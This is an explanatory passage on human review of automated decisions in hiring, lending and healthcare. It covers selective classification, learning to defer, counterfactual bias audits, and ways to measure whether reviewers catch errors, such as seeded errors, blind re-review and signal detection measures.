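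The second reason is novelty, where the case is unlike those the model learned from. A CV may list qualifications from a country that hardly appears in the training data, or a broken sensor may produce readings that no patient could have. A model can still assign a high probability to its prediction in such a case, so a check for unusual inputs can catch errors that the model's confidence score would miss. According to Hendrickx and colleagues, this check can run as a separate filter in front of any model, so an employer could add one to purchased software that it can't alter.

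Another method is to train several models and send a case to a person when they disagree. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, mention such ensembles among the established ways of estimating uncertainty. But models trained on the same records tend to share gaps, so agreement among five of them is weaker evidence that the prediction is correct than agreement among five independent checks.

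None of these methods is likely to catch another person's debt listed by mistake in a credit file that otherwise looks ordinary, so they don't replace review on request.

### Learning when the human is better

People should review the cases where they are more likely than the model to be right, and the model's uncertainty alone doesn't identify those cases. Suppose a model is right on 60% of one kind of loan application and a loan officer on 50%. The model is unsure about these applications, but giving them to the officer would lead to more errors. On another kind, the model is right 85% of the time and the officer, who can check the applicant's payslips, is right 95% of the time. The lender should give the officer the second kind, even though the model is more confident about it.

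Learning to defer is the study of systems that make this comparison. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) describes some of the early work. In 2017, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel proposed passing selected cases to a human to make a model's decisions fairer as well as more accurate. In 2020, Mozannar and Sontag developed a way to train a model that both predicts and chooses which cases to hand to a human.

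Bondi and colleagues tried a simple version on photographs from automatic wildlife cameras in the Serengeti, where the task was to say whether an animal was present. The model was right on 97.2% of the images and individual volunteers on 96.1%. If every image had gone to whichever of the two would get it right, accuracy would have been 99.4%. So even when a model and a person have similar error rates, dividing the cases well between them could improve accuracy considerably, provided they make errors on different cases.

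In one study, the system referred an image to people if its score fell within a middle range. The researchers chose that range by testing it on images with known answers. They settled on referring 1% of images, which would leave people with about 1,000 to review each month instead of 109,000.

A hospital could do something similar with old scans and later diagnoses. An employer would struggle because of the selective labels problem.

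### Re-scoring an applicant with a different sex, race and age

A counterfactual test checks for biased predictions, whereas the methods so far check for doubtful ones. It changes an applicant's protected characteristics and runs the software again. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) proposes using the change in score to decide which applications a person should review. Reviewing the 5% of decisions with the largest change found 55% of the harmed candidates, compared with 6% for a random 5%. Choosing applicants for review because they belonged to a disadvantaged group also found only 6%.

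Barach, an independent researcher, used US census income records from the public Adult dataset rather than data on real job applicants, and counted an income above $50,000 as advancing to the next stage. He trained the scoring model himself and gave it each person's sex, race and age group. He counted a candidate as harmed if the model rejected them but would have advanced them if those characteristics had been set to a privileged baseline.

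The test that ranks the candidates also determines which of them count as harmed, so every harmed candidate is among the 8% whose decisions change when the model re-scores them. The software could list every harmed candidate directly, without ranking anyone, so the 55% is weak evidence of how well the method would find discrimination established independently.

The ranking also becomes much less useful after the top 1% of decisions. About 132 of the 14,653 test records were harmed candidates, and reviewing the top 1%, roughly 147 records, finds half of them. Extending the review to 5% adds nearly 590 records but only about 7 more harmed candidates, which is little better than chance. Finding 80% of the harmed candidates requires reviewing 34% of all decisions.

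Men scored 7.5 points higher on average with their actual characteristics than with the privileged ones used as the baseline. This shouldn't happen if the privileged values were the most favourable, so the count of harmed candidates is less certain.

A more serious limit is that much of the disparity came through other details, such as education and working hours, which were correlated with sex and which the test did not change. Even after Barach corrected every changed decision, women advanced at 45% of the men's rate, up from 8% but well below the 80% guideline. Real hiring software may never receive an applicant's sex or race, in which case an auditor first has to work out which details act as proxies for them.

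The basic idea is still useful because re-scoring gives a recruiter a specific reason to look again at a particular person. Comparing shortlisting rates can reveal disparities the test misses.

### Confident errors

Selective classification works badly when a model has learned a misleading shortcut. Jones and colleagues studied several tasks, including detecting fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to rely on the tube as a sign of fluid. It may then give a high-confidence negative result for a patient who has fluid but no tube. A hospital would most want a radiologist to see this error, because the patient may be undiagnosed and untreated.

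In tests on five datasets, average accuracy on the remaining cases rose as the model abstained more often, but the group with the lowest accuracy gained much less. In a task about the meaning of sentences, abstaining on half of the cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst-off group and from 77% to 95% for the next group. In a task about hair colour in photographs, accuracy for the worst-off group fell, because the model was more likely to be wrong about people in that group when its confidence was high.

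Jones and colleagues chose datasets in which earlier research had found such shortcuts, so the results don't show how common the problem is. They also found that abstention helped all the groups when they trained models to perform similarly well for each one. This training requires the developer to know which group each person belongs to, and many employers and lenders don't have that information.

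A less dramatic failure occurs when the probabilities are right on average but wrong for a particular group. Suppose a lender's software gives each of 1,000 refusals a 5% chance of being wrong, and 50 of them are. The error rate is 4% among the 900 applicants from a majority group and 14% among the 100 from a minority group. If reviewers catch half of the errors, a refusal is worth reviewing only when its chance of being wrong is above 7.6%, so the lender would review none of them. Yet reviewing the minority group's refusals would have been worth $67 each.

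*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule doesn't give the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each possible answer. A lender could set different thresholds for approvals and refusals, but this wouldn't correct estimates that are wrong for one group of applicants. Correcting those requires data on how often the software is wrong about that group.

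### Withhold the uncertain prediction or flag it?

Once an organisation has picked out a doubtful case, it has to decide whether the reviewer sees the system's prediction. Sargeant and colleagues compare two options under UK law. With selective abstention, the system withholds an uncertain prediction and a person decides without it. With selective friction, the person sees the prediction with a yellow warning flag.

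Withholding or flagging uncertain predictions can burden groups that are under-represented in the data. A lender has less information about people with short or patchy credit histories, so its model will tend to be less certain about them. If some ethnic groups are more likely to have such histories, the lender will withhold or flag predictions about them more often, even though it applies the same threshold to everyone.

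The UK's Equality Act treats a neutral rule as indirect discrimination if it puts people who share a protected characteristic, such as race or sex, at a particular disadvantage and the organisation can't justify it as a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Sargeant and colleagues think that withholding the model's output is the riskier option. It sends some applicants into a slower process that depends more on the individual loan officer, while others get the speed and consistency of the model. The lender could say it wants to reduce errors, but it would need evidence that officers working alone make fewer of them. It would also have to explain why it didn't recalibrate the model or use flags instead.

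Flagging is easier to defend because it keeps everyone in the same process and gives the officer more information. But an officer may treat the flag as a reason to refuse the loan. Sargeant and colleagues are most troubled by cases in which the model tentatively recommends a loan and the officer refuses it. If that happens more often to one ethnic group, flagging harms the people it was meant to protect, and the lender may be unable to justify it.

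Their analysis is a legal argument about a hypothetical lender, and they say it is uncertain whether flags lead to better decisions. The available experiments slightly favour withholding the model's prediction from reviewers. In the Serengeti study, 198 people recruited online judged images that the system had deferred. They were right 61.9% of the time when told only that the model had deferred, and 58.4% when told nothing about the model. The reported averages imply about 59% when they saw both the deferral and the prediction.

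Withholding predictions has its own side effects. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested it on 259 clinicians, who chose treatments for hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have any combination of three conditions. The table shows the results for the predictions the system flagged as potentially harmful, nearly all of which were wrong.

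| What the clinician saw | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The prediction | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| A message that the model deferred | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions stopped the extra unneeded treatments, but clinicians still missed more needed treatments than they did without AI. They may have taken a withheld prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, even though they had confirmed beforehand that it didn't mean this. In a rough comparison, clinicians who had used such tools before showed little of this effect. The researchers chose which predictions to withhold by looking up the right diagnoses, which no hospital could do, so a real system would withhold more correct predictions and show more wrong ones.

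A lender can avoid part of the dilemma by limiting the extra review to uncertain refusals. The officer can then reverse a refusal but not a tentative approval. Applicants may still wait longer, so the lender should set a deadline. It might also help if the officer recorded her own view before seeing the flagged prediction, though none of these studies tested that combination.

### A queue of hard cases

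Targeting should help reviewers stay vigilant, because they see errors more often. In the lending example, about one reviewed file in four is wrong, instead of one in 20. But files that are hard for a model are often hard for people too.

This effect was large in the Serengeti experiment, where the model had got half of the images wrong. People who judged the images without seeing the model's prediction were right on 66.3% of those the model got right and 50.5% of those it got wrong, which is no better than chance. At those rates, replacing the model's answers with a person's reduces errors only if the model is wrong on more than 40% of the images. The participants were not wildlife experts, so trained staff might do better.

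A lender that measured its reviewers on ordinary files could therefore badly overestimate the value of targeted review. In the example, each of the 100 selected refusals was worth $161.50 to review. If hard files take twice as long and cost $60 each to review, and reviewers catch only 20% of the errors in them, the lender loses $6.50 on each review.

Limited review is harder to aim well when there are many cases. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) models experts as having limited capacity and a queue, so the decision to send them another case depends on how many are already waiting. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models reviewers whose accuracy rises with practice and then falls as they tire, and it accounts for their accumulated workload before assigning another case. An organisation without such software can set a daily limit on reviews and raise its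 threshold for sending cases to review when the queue grows. Where human review is mandatory, it needs more staff instead.

The Swedish breast screening trial used risk scores to choose which scans got a second reader. Its results suggest that sorting cases by risk can work well when reviewers can check the output directly. A lender should likewise favour doubtful cases that a reviewer can resolve, such as a disputed debt, over those where the reviewer could only make another guess about the future.

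### Why a random sample is necessary

A targeting rule creates its own version of the selective labels problem, because it produces evidence only about the cases it selects. The system in *To Defer or Not to Defer?* has this problem because it learns the right answer only for the cases it sends to an expert. If a lender's rule never selects self-employed applicants, its reviewers will never find a wrong refusal among them, and someone who uses the reviewers' findings to improve the rule will conclude that those applicants need no attention.

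Reviewers can estimate how many errors a selection rule misses by checking a random sample of the cases it didn't select. Suppose a lender's rule selects 500 of 10,000 loan refusals, and reviewers find that 100 of them were wrong. That one-in-five rate doesn't show how many wrong refusals the rule missed, so the lender also reviews 400 of the other 9,500, chosen at random, and finds that 12 were wrong. That is 3%, which suggests about 285 wrong refusals among the 9,500. The rule therefore found roughly 100 of 385 wrong refusals, or 26%.

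This estimate is rough because the sample contained only 12 errors. The true number of missed errors could plausibly be between 160 and 490, so the rule may have found as few as 17% of all errors or as many as 38%. Even at 38%, most of the lender's wrong refusals were going unreviewed. These numbers are also correct only if reviewers recognise every wrong refusal they see, so the lender has to measure their detection rate separately.

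The sample has to include cases that the model scored with high confidence, because uncertainty scores won't select them. It also has to include enough people from small groups. If a group makes up 2% of applicants, a simple random sample of 400 will contain about eight of its members, too few to reveal a high error rate. The lender can draw a larger random sample from that group and correct for the oversampling when it calculates the overall error rate. It could then discover that 14% of one group's refusals were wrong when the software estimated 5%.

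At an error rate of 3%, each review in the sample loses about $48.50 under the formula, or $19,400 for all 400. But the formula counts only the benefit to the person whose file is reviewed. If the 12 errors share a cause, such as a faulty data feed, the lender can correct it for everyone in the 9,500, including people whose files nobody has opened.

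## How can an organisation tell whether its review works?

To find out whether reviewers catch errors, an organisation has to test them on cases where it knows the right answer or can establish it. The override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers change, is the easiest figure to collect, but it doesn't show whether they changed the right ones. If two teams each review 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong, and each team overrides 50, one team could have caught every error and the other none.

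| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs corrected | 40 | 5 |
| Right outputs changed | 10 | 45 |
| Detection rate | 80% | 10% |
| False override rate | 1.1% | 4.7% |
| Errors after review | 20 | 90 |

Both teams have an override rate of 5%, but Team A removes more than half of the errors and Team B nearly doubles them. Changing 50 outputs at random would have corrected two or three errors, so Team B did only slightly better than chance. Both teams would also stay within Tasche's proposed ceiling on overrides of credit ratings, because neither changes more outputs than the system gets wrong.

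### Override rates in Poland and Spain

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. Clerks could change the result, but according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, early statistics indicated that they did so in just under 1% of cases. Later research put the figure below 4%.

These low override rates don't show that staff trusted the software. In a government evaluation, 44% of local job centres said that profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed. According to AlgorithmWatch, clerks rarely overrode the software mostly because they lacked time, but also because they feared repercussions if someone later questioned a decision. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides, according to EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025). The rules also made it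 difficult to change a person's category, according to the German research institute HIIG. *How Context Matters*, a study of the Polish system, concludes that policy, organisation, professionalism and technology all affected how staff oversaw it.

The override rate also missed some overrides. Some caseworkers adjusted the answers they entered so that the software would produce a different profile. They were then recorded as agreeing with the system when they had overruled it.

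Nobody can calculate a detection rate for the Polish system, because there was no clear standard for a correct profile. The ministry adjusted the formula to put about 60% of people in the middle profile and 20% in each of the other two, without estimating each person's chance of finding work.

In Spain, an external audit of VioGén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. If 5% of the recommendations were wrong, officers could have reached that rate by overriding only the wrong ones or by overriding only correct ones.

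### Planting errors in the queue

The most direct way to test whether reviewers catch errors is to plant some in the cases they review. The EDPS describes a version used in X-ray security screening, called Threat Image Projection. The software shows screeners realistic but fictional threats at unpredictable intervals, then immediately tells them whether they spotted each one.

A health insurer could test its physician reviewers with closed files. It would choose cases in which several specialists independently agreed that the patient qualified for care, remove the patients' identities, and attach an incorrect recommendation to refuse. Physicians would receive these files among their ordinary work. The insurer would also include closed files with correct recommendations, since a physician could catch every incorrect refusal simply by reversing all refusals.

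An insurer that plants known errors in its review queue can measure how often reviewers catch the kinds of error it thought to plant. It may not learn how often they catch real ones, which can be subtler. Mistaken dates are easy to plant, but a poor prediction is harder because someone must first establish what the right prediction would have been. Planting also makes errors more common and may keep reviewers alert, so the measured rate could be too high for a queue without planted errors. An insurer that wants to rely on the result should therefore keep planting them.

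A seeded case must never affect a real person. The insurer should use invented or thoroughly anonymised patients and block the case from producing a letter or payment. It should also keep seeded cases out of its statistics and the model's training data, and give reviewers extra time so that real patients don't wait longer. Staff should know that tests happen, but not when, and managers shouldn't discipline anyone over a few misses. Missed cases are more useful for training reviewers. The EDPS cites research in which exposure to a system's failures during training reduced automation bias.

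### A second reviewer who hasn't seen the output

In blind re-review, an organisation draws a random sample of finished cases, including those where the first reviewer left the system's output unchanged. A second person decides each case from the original evidence, without seeing the system's output or the first decision. A third person then judges the cases where the two decisions differ, without knowing who made which decision.

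Suppose a lender samples 300 applications. Its loan officers agreed with the software on 294 of them, but reviewers who couldn't see the software's output reached the same answer as the software on 240. If both groups were equally skilled and otherwise had the same information, the software's output probably swayed about 54 decisions. It may have improved some of them, so someone has to judge the disputed files.

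Blind re-review uses real errors, so it avoids the main weakness of seeding. But the same false record can mislead both reviewers, and the second may lack information the first got from talking to the applicant. If only 5% of outputs are wrong, the lender must also read about 2,000 files in full to find 100 errors.

Rereading only the overrides takes less work. The number of right overrides minus the number of wrong ones is the net number of errors that review removed. This check can't give a detection rate, because it doesn't count the errors that reviewers missed.

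Both methods expose personal files to more people, so the lender should limit access and hide names where it can. If a re-reviewer finds that the lender wrongly refused a real applicant, the lender also has to reopen the case, even if that complicates the measurement.

### Waiting for outcomes, or drawing lots

Later outcomes can show whether reviewers had useful information that the model lacked. Suppose loan officers approve 400 applicants to whom the model gave a 20% chance of default. If the model is accurate and the officers added nothing, about 80 should default, give or take 16. If only 48 do, the officers probably chose well, although easier loan terms could also explain the result.

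This method takes months or years and usually leaves out the people the officers refused (the selective labels problem). It also works badly when bad outcomes are rare. Tasche notes that banks with few defaults have to check their models largely by analysing overrides. With so few defaults, these banks also have little evidence of whether the overrides were right.

Random assignment gives the best evidence of what review changes overall. An organisation randomly sends some cases to a reviewer and lets the system decide the rest. The two groups should then be alike apart from the review, so a difference in later complaints, delays or repayments is probably due to it. Unlike seeded errors, a third group decided by people without the system would test for what Gaube and colleagues call synergy, in which people and AI together outperform either alone.

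Random assignment needs many cases when errors are rare. If review reduced the share of people with a bad outcome from 5% to 3.9%, an organisation would need about 5,500 cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would also have to record the outcome the same way for both groups. A lender cannot do this for applicants whom both the model and the officers refuse.

An organisation can't randomly withhold a review that the law requires, and it shouldn't withhold one before a dismissal or the end of a patient's care. It can test a second review on top of the required one, or randomly vary whether reviewers see the AI's output before recording their own view. Randomly choosing which cases get a review is easier to defend where review is optional and staff can't cover every case. If reviewers can read only 500 of 1,000 files, choosing the 500 at random doesn't reduce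 the number of people who get a review, though it gives up the benefit of targeting. Everyone should still be able to request a review, and the organisation should stop the trial early if either group is clearly suffering more harm.

### Ability and readiness to disagree

A reviewer can raise her detection rate simply by disagreeing more often. Signal detection theory separates this readiness from her ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones. The usual measure of ability is

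*d*′ = *z*(detection rate) − *z*(false override rate),

where *z* converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve. Someone who overrides at random has a *d*′ of 0, however often she disagrees. Team A scores about 3.1 and Team B about 0.4.

Suppose a manager tells a third team to challenge the software more. Its detection rate rises from 40% to 60%, but its false override rate rises from 4% to about 10.7%. The team's *d*′ is 1.5 before and after, so its members have become more willing to disagree but no better at recognising errors. If 50 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, errors left after review rise from 68 to about 121. A manager who looked only at the detection rate would think the instruction had worked.

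In a targeted queue where 250 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, the team would leave about 180 errors either way. So how readily reviewers should disagree with the AI depends on how common errors are, as well as on the losses in the value-of-review formula.

The formula for *d*′ assumes that the reviewers' impressions of right and wrong outputs follow bell curves of equal width. It also gives no finite value if they catch every error or none. An auditor should therefore also ask for the two underlying rates.

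### How many seeded errors are enough?

If reviewers catch 60 of 100 errors planted to test them, the 95% interval for their detection rate runs from roughly 50% to 69%. Halving the width of that interval would take about four times as many planted errors.

| Seeded errors | Caught | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 39% to 78% |
| 100 | 60 | 50% to 69% |
| 400 | 240 | 55% to 65% |

If reviewers catch 60 of 100 seeded errors, an auditor can reject a claim that they catch 80% of such errors. She can't confirm that they meet a 60% target, because their true rate may be only 50%. She also can't conclude that another office's reviewers, who caught 70 of 100, are better, because the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −3 to +23 percentage points.

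The interval allows only for chance, not for the possibility that the seeds were easier to spot than real errors. It is also too narrow if a few weak reviewers account for most of the misses. If ten reviewers each received ten seeds, the result measures the team's performance but provides little information about any one reviewer.

The false override rate, the share of correct outputs that reviewers wrongly change, needs a larger sample because most outputs are right, so even a small rate affects many people. If reviewers wrongly change 2 of 100 correct outputs, the confidence interval for the rate is about 0.6% to 7%, which means 5 to 67 new errors among 950 correct outputs. If they also catch 60% of 50 wrong outputs, they make about 30 corrections, so the auditor can't tell whether review does more good than harm. If they wrongly changed 20 of 1,000 correct outputs instead, the range would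 narrow to between 12 and 29 new errors, and the auditor could be fairly confident that review helps.

### Warning signs in ordinary records

Existing records can't measure detection, but they can show an organisation where to test first.

| Warning sign | Innocent explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers spend a few seconds on each case | The decision depends on one fact, such as whether a licence has expired | Whether anyone could verify that fact in the time |
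| Reviewers agree with nearly every output | The system is rarely wrong | Whether they catch seeded errors |
| Most overrides concern one group of applicants | The software misreads that group's records, such as foreign qualifications | Whether blind reviewers make the same changes |
| Many files contain identical written reasons | The files share a fault, or the form offers a fixed list of reasons | Whether each file contains the fact cited |
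| Nearly all overrides go in one direction | The model is too strict or too lenient | Whether its predictions match later outcomes |
| Staff edit data just before the system scores a case | They are correcting typing mistakes | Whether the edits match the documents |

If most overrides lower borrowers' credit ratings, Tasche recommends checking whether the model underestimates the risk of default. The officers' written reasons may also point to a risk that the model leaves out. If the reasons are all identical, the bank can't learn from them how to improve the model, even when the decisions are right.

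Managers' targets can explain several warning signs. Robodebt was an Australian scheme that sent debt notices to welfare recipients. According to the EDPS, many employees processed these notices without proper review because policies and performance targets favoured volume over accuracy. Retraining those employees would have done little to improve review while the targets remained.

Clean records are only weak reassurance, because staff who know that managers watch the time per case can leave a file open while they do something else. Results from well-disguised seeded errors are harder to fake.

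### What regulators want on record

As of December 2026, the rules described so far require organisations to keep various records of review, but none sets a minimum detection rate. Banking supervisors ask for the most records. The 2006 Basel text quoted by Tasche requires banks to monitor cases in which staff overrode a model's rating, excluded variables or altered inputs. Bank experts who reject a proposed rating typically have to record both that rating and the final one, with their reasons. Similar monitoring in Poland could have revealed the caseworkers who changed people's answers.

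According to Mondaq, the ICO expects monthly bias reviews in UK recruitment. These reviews won't reveal errors that affect every group equally. Employers in Colorado should check which record-keeping duties from the August draft remain in the adopted rules.

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, contrast two ways to test whether an organisation meets the oversight duties in the EU's AI Act. An auditor could use a checklist, with items such as whether a stop button exists and whether staff are trained. Or the auditor could watch overseers at work for a set period and measure whether they detect wrong outputs and override them correctly.

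A checklist is cheap, but an organisation can pass it with reviewers who catch nothing. Testing reviewers provides evidence of whether they catch errors, but it requires people who can run experiments, and the results may not apply to another workplace. It is also unclear how often to repeat the test, or whether a software update or change of staff should prompt a new one. Langer and colleagues suggest adding a test when a checklist is inconclusive. That would spare small businesses some expense, but a checklist result can be clear and still wrong. It would be better to require testing based on how much harm missed errors could do, so that an insurer refusing care would have to test its physicians even if its paperwork was perfect.

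The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is long enough to check timestamps or run a blind re-review, but too short to compare decisions with loan defaults, which may take a year or more to appear.
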